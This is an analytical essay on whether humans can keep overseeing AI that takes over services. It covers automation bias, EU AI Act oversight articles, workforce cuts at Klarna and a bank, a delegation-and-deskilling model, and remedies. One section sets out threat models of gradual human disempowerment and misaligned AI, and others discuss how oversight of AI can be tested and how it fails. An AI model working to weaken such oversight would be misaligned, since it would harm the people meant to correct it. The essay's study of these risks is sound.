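Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it the longer they do it.

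They also doubt that better explanations from the AI will solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the first three steps of oversight fairly closely. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to detect anomalies in a high-risk system and to interpret, override and stop it. For certain systems that identify people by their physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

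Most of these duties fall first on the company that makes the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 has no equivalent of the fourth step. A hospital could safely stop a faulty triage system and have nobody ready to do the triage. The article does require that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

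Neither article's requirements apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the part that contains them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include many systems for recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

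Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, had already objected to relying on rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and letting agencies and vendors blame the person meant to catch its mistakes. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

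The Allegheny workers overruled wrong scores more often than right ones, so Green's pessimism about people's abilities does not hold everywhere. Radiologists often failed to overrule wrong AI results, even with the image in front of them. Nobody could have predicted either result from the job descriptions, which strengthens Green's case for evidence.

Planted errors could supply that evidence. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find about 40 of 50 planted ones, and a reviewer who catches 60% would find about 30, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method, though they warn that managers could misuse the results to judge staff. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if the organisation artificially raises the number of failures. Adding 50 planted errors to the 100 real ones in the example would raise the total by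 half, so the organisation would have to spread them out and tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

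## What happens to staffing and training when AI takes over a service

If overseers find a serious fault and switch an AI off, somebody else has to do its work. According to the fourth premise, organisations that delegate to AI will have fewer people who can do it. This could happen because they employ fewer staff or hire fewer beginners, or because the AI makes it harder for clients to reach the staff who remain. Much of the evidence on staff cuts comes from customer service, where some companies have handed most of their enquiries to AI and a few have publicly changed their minds.

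### Klarna's cuts and its partial return to people

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to Customer Experience Dive, it handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Finextra reports that the company's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it did not replace people who left, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to cut it to 2,000. He told Fortune (2024) that employees would receive some of the savings as faster pay rises.

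In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality", and promised that customers could always reach a human. The change was very small, though news outlets called it a reversal. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the company had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot scheme and still did not plan to replace employees who left other roles. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the pilot was eventually meant to replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna hired through contractors. The AI went on handling two-thirds of enquiries, and the pilot was not meant to take that work back. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that its headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, while its revenue had risen by 104%.

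These figures are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than they look. The headcount includes engineers and marketers but not the contractors' agents, who did much of the customer service. The figure of 700 agents compares workloads and doesn't mean 700 people lost their jobs. Klarna also measures the fall from a date more than a year before the assistant launched, so other causes may have contributed. None of the figures shows how many trained people could answer customers before and after the launch.

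They do show how much Klarna depends on the assistant. If people answer one enquiry in three and the assistant fails, their workload triples. The freelance scheme might help. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* points out that agents who log in as needed let the company add cover when demand jumps. But freelancers who work only occasionally get less practice.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts more clearly. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the staff stay. This was easy because the bank acted within weeks, whereas a company that changes its mind after two years has to recruit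 and train new people.

Organisations disappointed with AI don't necessarily go back to human staff. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return. Yet 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace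 with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Employers mostly achieved this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The people who could step in today are still at work. If AI is shrinking the supply of people who can step in when it fails, it is doing so mainly by reducing the number who will be experienced in ten years.

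Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this gap to 9 points, which could be due to chance. The market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, but AI may also affect graduate jobs most, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly did tasks for people but did not show the same pattern where it mostly helped people do them, which is more suggestive of a role for AI.

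In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns, using government data from 21 US states to compare workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44. The last column of the table shows how much further young people's employment fell in exposed industries, compared with other industries and with older workers. All the percentages are converted from the paper's log estimates.

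| Period | Young workers, exposed industries | Older workers, exposed industries | Relative change for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −10% | −7% | −15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −23% | −7% | −18% |
| 2022 to 2025 | −13% | +2% | −16% |

Employment of young workers in these industries fell about as much in two recessions long before ChatGPT, so a fall in junior employment is not by itself a sign of AI. AI could still have caused the recent decline, because different shocks can produce the same pattern, and the decline was much larger than the changes in ordinary periods between recessions. The one clear difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, whereas this time their employment may have risen slightly.

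Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms should help to identify the cause, but the two main studies that do this disagree. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used CVs and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms. They counted 10,433 firms as adopters because these firms had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at the adopters had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer junior staff. There was no similar drop in senior employment.

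Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked official employment records to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, at 7,000 workplaces. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut it more than other workplaces. The estimates were precise enough to rule out modest differences.

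The studies may both be right, because they define adoption differently. An employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot has not necessarily handed any work over to it, while one that hires someone to build AI into its operations is more likely to have. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before many companies had AI agents that could complete a task alone. The American result is more relevant to delegation, but junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when firms had had little time to automate anything. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those expectations were too high, the decline could be temporary.

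### How a missing intake shows up years later

The number of experienced staff can hold steady for years after a service stops training new ones. For example, a hypothetical team has 100 experienced people, and a tenth of them leave each year. It hires ten beginners a year, who take three years to become experienced. If it stops hiring beginners, those already in training keep the number of experienced people at 100 for about three years. Five years after that, it has 59. If the team then starts hiring again, the first recruits take another three years to qualify, and by then only 43 experienced people are left.

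The American payroll figures show a much milder effect. If a profession permanently took in a fifth fewer beginners and nothing else changed, it would eventually have about a fifth fewer experienced people. That would be a serious loss in a service already short of staff, but the service would still have experienced people to fall back on.

Beginners also need to learn from the jobs that remain. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation to AI threatens the "apprenticeship pipeline". People in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which organisations are most likely to give to AI first. Junior staff would then miss the experience that develops judgement, and the future workforce would be less ready to oversee AI. The paper contains no data on whether this has happened. They suggest that the system that allocates work should track what each junior can do, give them tasks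 just beyond that level, and withdraw AI help as they improve.

Some evidence supports the middle step. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that at firms adopting AI, the tasks most exposed to it increasingly disappeared from advertisements for junior jobs, and senior tasks did not measurably replace them. Juniors were promoted only slightly more often. So there is little sign that employers are giving beginners harder work in place of the routine work they have lost.

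The evidence that beginners learn less on the job as a result is much weaker. In a survey of 70 senior executives by the consultancy BCG, 53% mentioned slower development of junior staff and 33% a decline in mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing. These are the impressions of a small group of managers, and BCG sells advice on such problems. Taking away routine tasks also slows learning only if beginners learned much from them, which was probably true of some tasks. A support agent who has answered a thousand ordinary questions about refunds will notice a strange one. But an agent who has already reset hundreds of passwords may learn little from resetting another.

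### Getting from the AI to a person

A company can keep its trained staff and still leave customers without help if they can't reach those staff. Companies often track "containment", the share of contacts that end without a human agent. This is a poor measure of whether the AI has solved anything. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves the problem for 600, another 200 reach an agent, and the last 200 give up. The company can report 80% containment, although a fifth of these customers got no help.

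Klarna's figures leave the same uncertainty. The assistant "handles" two-thirds of enquiries, but chatbots often fail to resolve the requests they take, as the survey by Kagan and colleagues showed. Klarna also reports a 25% drop in repeat issues, which could mean that answers improved or that customers stopped trying. One outside test was fairly reassuring about access to human staff. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer quoted by Ivanova, found that the bot recited the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person, working "basically as a filter".

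Outsiders can properly judge access to human help only if a company publishes how many people asked for a human, how many reached one, how long they waited, and whether the agent could solve the problem. Such figures are scarce, so reduced access is the least documented way a human backstop can shrink.

### One day without the AI

Suppose a service receives 10,000 contacts a day. An AI handles 80% of them, and staff handle the other 2,000. The staff could handle 2,200, which leaves a 10% margin on a normal day. Then the AI fails for one day. All 10,000 contacts go to the staff, who handle 2,200 and leave 7,800 waiting. When the AI returns the next morning, the staff can handle only 200 extra contacts a day, so clearing the backlog takes 39 days.

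In general, after an outage of *D* days,

days to clear the backlog = *D* × (all daily contacts − staff capacity) ÷ (staff capacity − normal daily contacts for staff)

A few more staff make little difference to the size of the backlog but a great difference to how long it lasts:

| Staff can handle per day | Backlog after one day | Spare capacity per day | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | never |
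| 2,200 | 7,800 | 200 | 39 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 500 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that people have to clear the whole backlog. If the restored AI can handle its usual 80% of the waiting contacts, staff can clear the remaining 1,560 in about eight days. If staff can identify the 2,000 contacts that always need a person and answer those first during the outage, the AI can handle the entire backlog when it returns.

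An AI that gives wrong answers is harder to recover from than one that is switched off. If a faulty update makes a day's answers unreliable, people may have to recheck all 8,000 contacts, which would take 40 days at 200 a day. Customers who ring again to ask what has happened would add to the queue.

Companies seldom publish what happens to their queues when an AI service fails, so the best illustration comes from older software. In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted flights across the United States, and Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes. Employees had to match crews to aircraft by hand while pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone for instructions. Every new flight added to the work, so the airline caught up only by flying about a third of its schedule for several days. It cancelled about 16,900 flights in all. A hospital or an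 emergency line has far less freedom to turn people away while its staff catch up.

### A legal right to a person

Several laws now give people some right to deal with a human. The oldest in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, but not ordinary customer service. Where it allows such automated decisions, it generally gives people the right to ask for human intervention.

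An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, Directive 2023/2673, goes further for that sector. Since 19 June 2026, it has let consumers reach a person on request when a company uses tools such as chatbots to explain a contract before they sign it, and in justified cases afterwards. Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, covers large companies and basic services such as energy and telecoms. Customers can insist on a person, and companies are expected to answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. The law took effect in December 2025 but gave companies a year to adapt, which is now ending. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a human on request.

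A right to speak to a person adds work for the remaining staff. In the example above, if 5% of the 8,000 people the AI normally serves asked for a human, the staff would face 2,400 contacts a day but could handle only 2,200. The queue would grow by 200 every day, even without an outage. A right without a time limit may therefore give people little more than a place in a queue. Spain's three-minute standard is stronger because a company can meet it only by employing enough agents or giving customers less reason to ask for them.

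Even a quick answer is of little use if the agent can only read out what the AI has already said. European data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 says that the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A regulator can easily check how quickly agents answer, but not how competent they are. These rights also protect customers on ordinary days, but a company could comply with all of them and still have a fifth of the staff it would need if its AI failed.

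### When AI strengthens the backstop

AI can also enable people to give more help. Where staff are scarce, an employer may use it to help existing staff do more, without cutting jobs. In Massachusetts, where doctors are in short supply, a doctor who no longer handles routine requests has more time for patients who need her. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Some had taken on new work checking what AI produced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly helped people with their tasks, especially for experienced workers.

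Customer advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code. Now they type a request to an AI tool. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the company's AI tools have cut the time spent on each case by 64%. At that rate, an adviser can deal with nearly three times as many cases, or spend much longer on the difficult ones.

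Whether such a tool strengthens the backstop depends on how the employer uses the time it saves. A service with 100 advisers might now be able to do all its old work in 36% of the time. If the employer keeps all 100, they can help more customers on a normal day and still do all the old work by hand if the tool fails. If it keeps only 36, customers may notice no difference until the tool fails, when the service can handle only about a third of its cases. Keeping the other 64 advisers costs money every day, and an employer that bought the tool to save on wages has little reason to keep them.

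## Whether reliance and skill loss reinforce each other, and how to interrupt them

A company that cuts its advisers from 100 to 36 also makes it harder to reach a person, which gives customers another reason to use the AI. If enough of them do, the five-step argument becomes a loop, in which weaker human service leads to more delegation, which weakens human service further. Lost skill could complete the loop, because the AI compares better with people who are out of practice. Longer queues could also complete it, even if the remaining staff were as good as ever.

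A loop like this can level off. Suppose a 10-point rise in delegation makes human service bad enough to cause a further 4-point rise, which causes another 1.6, and so on. Delegation would stop rising after about 17 points in total. If each rise instead caused a larger one, with the first 10 points causing another 12, delegation would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it or people had nothing left to delegate.

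### How two similar learners can end up far apart

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to an AI. Let *s* be the learner's skill, *a* the AI's skill and *p* the share of tasks the learner delegates, all between 0 and 1. The average loss, meaning how far the work falls short of perfect, is (1 − *s*)² when the learner does a task and (1 − *a*)² when the AI does. Skill and delegation then change at these rates:

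change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

change in *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, the learner gains skill from the tasks she does alone, and gains it faster when she has more left to learn. She loses skill through the tasks she delegates, at a rate set by Δ. In the second equation, she delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

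If a teacher fixes the share of delegated tasks, only the first equation matters. Whatever its starting level, skill settles at (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where gains from practice equal losses from disuse. With Δ = 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and one who always delegates 40% ends up with 0.43.

When learners instead choose how much to delegate, changes in skill and delegation reinforce each other. There are then two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, and the other with zero skill (the level of someone who never practises) and total delegation. Between them is an unstable balance at *s* = *a*, where the learner and the AI are equally good. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (*a* = 0.5, κ = 3, Δ = 2), this balance is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one-third. A learner who starts at that skill and delegates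 slightly less than a third of her tasks improves, overtakes the AI and delegates even less, while one who delegates slightly more than a third falls behind the AI and delegates even more.

The table follows two such learners, calculated in steps of one time unit:

| Time | Skill, starting at 30% delegation | Delegation | Skill, starting at 40% delegation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 40% |
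| 1 | 0.51 | 30% | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 26% | 0.42 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 14% | 0.24 | 90% |
| eventually | 1 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the learner has to reach 0.8 before she starts to delegate less, and the balance point moves to a delegation level of 11%. The learner who started at 30% and reached full skill with the weaker AI now ends up with none. Huang and Vishnoi prove that more starting points lead to low skill as the AI improves, and that almost all of them do as it approaches perfection.

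The decline can also look like progress at first. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 40% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.32, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But she ends up with the AI's loss of 0.25, while without AI her loss would have fallen towards zero. Practising alone, she would have overtaken this AI after about 0.7 time units and an AI with a skill of 0.8 after about 5, so the better AI looks like a good choice for much longer.

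These results follow from the assumptions, and Huang and Vishnoi don't offer the model as a measurement of real people. They fitted it to one set of figures, which they made up to show the method. They also found two resting points in variants where people misjudge the AI or learn from its answers, though they relied partly on simulation. But all the modelled learners can become perfect by practising, and none of them checks the AI's work. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) also assumes that people learn little from a task when they use AI and lose skill through disuse. In its model, users can manage routine work while becoming less able to cope with anything unusual, but this decline also comes from the equations rather than from observing people.

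The most doubtful step in the loop is the one from skill loss to more delegation. Learners in the model get accurate feedback and know when the AI is doing better than they are. Real people may not notice that they have got worse, and then the decline would give them no reason to delegate more. Their false confidence would slow the loop, but it would also make them bad at judging when they need help.

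Huang and Vishnoi describe how following learners over time could test their model. It predicts that learners who start above the predicted boundary will lose skill and delegate more, while those who start below it will gain skill and delegate less. It would count against the model if starting positions did not predict later skill, or if early reliance made no difference among people who began with equal skill.

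### A loop that nobody has tested as a whole

Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, proposes a "delegation feedback loop" in words. As AI improves, people delegate easier and easier tasks. They then get less practice, their abilities weaken, and tasks they used to manage start to seem worth delegating. Eliav calls the difficulty at which people hand a task over the delegation threshold. (The paper defines it as the level *below* which people delegate, but the argument makes sense only if they delegate tasks above it.)

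In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate more only when the AI does better work. Eliav's users, however, delegate things they could easily do themselves, such as a two-sentence email declining a meeting, so convenience is enough to start the loop between reliance and skill loss. But writing such an email provides only about thirty seconds of practice, so people would have to delegate a great many of these tasks, or harder ones, to lose much skill.

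Eliav's main evidence that the threshold for delegating to AI has fallen is that people used ChatGPT for essays and code in 2022 and for short emails by 2024. But surveys of what people use AI for can't show that the same people have become more willing to delegate. In one large dataset, the average length of requests grew about fourfold in a year, mainly because of complex programming work, so people may be delegating both easier and harder tasks than before.

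Eliav acknowledges that no study has followed people over time to test the complete loop, or tracked the same people's abilities over several years of AI use. The paper calls this absence "more troubling than reassuring", but missing studies are not evidence for or against the loop. Eliav also says that not all AI use is harmful and that the loop is reversible in principle.

### Where an unreliable provider would enter

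Both accounts begin with capable AI, and neither needs a human provider to let anyone down. But Huang and Vishnoi note that loss can include time and effort as well as accuracy, so it is easy to add a wait to their model. Suppose that clients choose between the AI and a human provider of skill *s*, and that waiting for the human adds a cost *w*. Clients then delegate more whenever

(1 − *s*)² + *w* > (1 − *a*)²

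With an AI of skill 0.5 and no wait, a provider wins clients back once her skill is above 0.5. With a wait penalty of 0.16, she needs a skill above 0.7, and with a penalty above 0.25, even a perfect provider keeps losing clients. A penalty of 0.16 also makes a provider who starts with a skill of 0.5 and 30% delegation end at the bottom of the skill range instead of the top. Unreliable service can therefore have the same effect on the loop as a more capable AI.

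This version assumes that a provider gets less practice whenever a client leaves, but a doctor with a long waiting list does so only if so many patients leave that her schedule empties.

### What could stop the loop

People who see an AI make a mistake often turn back to humans, and this aversion could slow the cycle of reliance and skill loss. Huang and Vishnoi tested one form of it, in which learners react more strongly when their own work beats the AI's. By their equations, it helps only people who are already better than the AI. Those who are worse don't see their work beat the AI's, so they keep delegating. Underestimating the AI protects more people. A learner who believes that an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a skill of 0.5 behaves as if it did, and may practise enough to surpass the AI's actual skill. Until then, she does worse work than the AI would have done.

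Competition from AI could also improve human services. Suppose a medical practice gets 110 requests a day and can handle 100, so its queue grows by 10 a day. If 15 patients a day start asking a chatbot instead, the queue shrinks by 5 a day. The doctors stay fully occupied, waits fall, and patients have less reason to use the chatbot. This works only if the practice keeps its doctors when demand falls. Employers may not, and there is little evidence so far that such competition makes human providers faster or more attentive.

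If AI became very reliable, the loop between reliance and skill loss might matter less because people would have less need to check each case. Some people would still need to be able to take over during outages. In the lowest-skill state of Huang and Vishnoi's model, the AI does everything, so the average loss is the AI's own, which is 0.25 if its skill is 0.5 but only 0.0025 if its skill is 0.95. If the better AI is unavailable 1% of the time and people with no skill have to replace it, the average loss rises to about 0.0125, and outages cause four-fifths of it.

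### The same argument about whole societies

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about society as a whole, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments now depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to consider people's interests. That reason weakens if AI does more of the work. AI may also produce more of the culture that shapes what people want, and political institutions may come to run with little participation from citizens. Losing influence in one of these areas can make people more likely to lose it in another.

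*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people and institutions handing over important decisions because automated systems seem more capable, efficient or reliable, so human unreliability contributes here too. Each handover could be reasonable on its own, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. People's loss of influence would be permanent only if they also lost every realistic way to regain it, which in a single service would mean losing the human backstop.

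*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI's earnings. The notes argue that the people who run governments and AI companies would probably lose power too only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it didn't pursue the goals people intend. Otherwise, a few people would more likely hold most of the power. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

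The point about ownership is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would be disempowered, but it is little comfort to people who own nothing. The point about time is weaker, because people can respond to a slow decline only if they can notice it and still have the skill and authority to act, and the loop would weaken all three. The reply also relies on help from AI, but people would have to be able to tell good help from bad. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how that judgment could fail with an AI that only gives advice. The AI's influence grows as the user stops questioning its advice, so even if a check before launch finds that no single answer can do much harm, that may not remain true later.

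Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political resistance and open conflict. Small examples of such resistance already exist. Commonwealth Bank's staff union disputed the bank's reasons for cutting jobs, and Spain now requires large companies to let customers insist on speaking to a person. Neither example shows that resistance would be strong enough, but a forecast that omits it will exaggerate how smoothly people lose control.

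### Better access, or a harder route to the AI

The most direct way to address the first premise is to make good human help easier to get. The evidence that this would reduce reliance on AI is thin, since no study has shown that chatbot use falls when waits get shorter. Better access is also expensive, because it requires hiring more doctors and, where doctors are scarce, training them first. But shorter waits help patients even if they don't reduce AI use.

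An institution can also make delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty to each delegated task, which could represent self-control, a training goal or deliberate friction. In their model, a penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5. This could suit a trainee who has a teacher to ask, but it would be cruel to a patient who has no doctor, because it would make her only source of help worse without giving her another.

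### Practice without AI

Tsim and colleagues say that, of the harms to learners, deskilling is in principle the easiest to treat, because an employer can bring back the practice that AI displaced. There is a precedent in aviation, where a 2013 safety alert from the US aviation authority encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that a system that allocates work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI.

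The guidance to airlines is a reasonable precaution, but it does not show how much practice is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the amount needed depends almost entirely on how fast skills decay. With Δ = 2, people would have to do 89% of the work themselves to hold skill at 0.8, which would defeat the purpose of having the AI. With Δ = 0.1, they would have to do only 29%. Nobody knows the right value for any profession, and the colonoscopy studies from Poland and Japan had conflicting results.

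The type of practice matters as well. The airline pilots in Casner's simulator were weakest at navigating without the map display and diagnosing faults. They needed to practise those tasks, because extra landings by hand would not have corrected this weakness.

Doing some procedures without AI to maintain doctors' skills may harm patients. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma by 8.1 points, as the pooled trials found, then doctors who do one procedure in ten without it would miss an adenoma in about 8 more patients per 1,000 procedures overall. Practising on recordings or simulators avoids this, but takes time that doctors could spend with patients.

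### AI that teaches instead of answering

How a tool helps learners may matter more than how often they use it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of full answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

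| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot relied on it too heavily and learned less than those who had no AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but it did not improve exam results, even though its users did far better than anyone else in practice. A school that judged the tools by practice grades would have thought both were helping. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

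Fan cautions that the experiment suggests but does not establish that better design can reduce the harm. The result does fit Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who asked the AI about concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write all the code.

*StudentBench* (2026) found, encouragingly, that students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The AI tutors planned lessons around each student's earlier mistakes. However, the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered too fast or kept switching browser tabs. Those students may be the most likely to let an AI do the work for them.

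Guided tutoring can be frustrating. In *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*, chemistry students complained that the tutor would not let them solve problems in their own order. It also kept asking questions when they were stuck and needed the answer. A student who finds this annoying can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Close supervision is also expensive. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 students in which 17 expert tutors supervised the AI and reviewed every message it drafted. That may be a sensible way to begin, but it doesn't solve a shortage of tutors.

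### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who reads the AI's answer first may never form an opinion of her own. If she has to record her judgement before reading it, she keeps practising, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible.

If the AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the doctor is right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 22 cases on average, including 8.5 of the 10 the AI gets wrong. A second doctor could find most of the AI's errors by examining fewer than a quarter of the cases. If the first doctor copied the AI's answers, there would be no disagreements to examine.

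The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's advice depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes, which is less likely when a case is hard for everyone. People may also hold on to their first answer too firmly. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants always made an estimate before seeing the advice, and they could still rely too little on a good algorithm. A good test would have half of a group of radiologists rate each image before seeing the AI's rating, and compare how many of the AI's errors each half accepted.

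The main drawback is the time this takes. A Care Connect doctor who spent one minute per patient writing down her own view would spend 40 to 50 minutes a day on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose asking experts for a written rationale as well, which would take longer. They also warn that overseers who are asked to verify too much will start approving requests without thought, and suggest adding friction only where a case is important or uncertain. That saves time, but it depends on the system to flag its own uncertain cases, and a faulty triage system that made wrong assessments with high confidence would not trigger the extra check.

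### Known errors and reserve staff

Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes. Planted errors can also help answer this question. A manager could gradually increase the number of agents and stop when the reviewer began to miss more of the planted errors. Reviewing 50 planted cases at two minutes each takes less than two hours. It takes more time and money to invent realistic errors, make certain that none reaches a patient, and retrain people or hire more of them when the results are bad. Retraining or hiring is necessary because testing alone doesn't stop the decline.

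None of this helps much if too few people remain to take over. A minimum staffing rule addresses the fourth premise directly by requiring an organisation to keep enough trained people to maintain a stated level of service without the AI. In the earlier outage example, raising capacity from 2,200 to 3,000 contacts a day cut the time needed to clear the backlog from 39 days to a week. The service has to pay for that extra 36% every day, even though most days have no outage.

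One company acting alone would find such a reserve hard to justify, because a competitor without one could charge less. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about safety checks in markets for AI agents, and conclude that regulators need to set minimum standards that nobody can skip to save money. A staffing rule would also need to count only people who can still do the work, or a company could meet it with staff who had not handled a case alone for years.

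On a normal day, the service with capacity for 3,000 contacts uses only 2,000 of it, so its reserve staff could take over 1,000 of the 8,000 contacts the AI usually handles. They would get regular unaided practice, and more customers would reach a person. After an outage, they could pause this work to clear the backlog. The service would still have to pay their wages, and answers on those 1,000 contacts would be slower, and worse wherever the AI is better than the staff.
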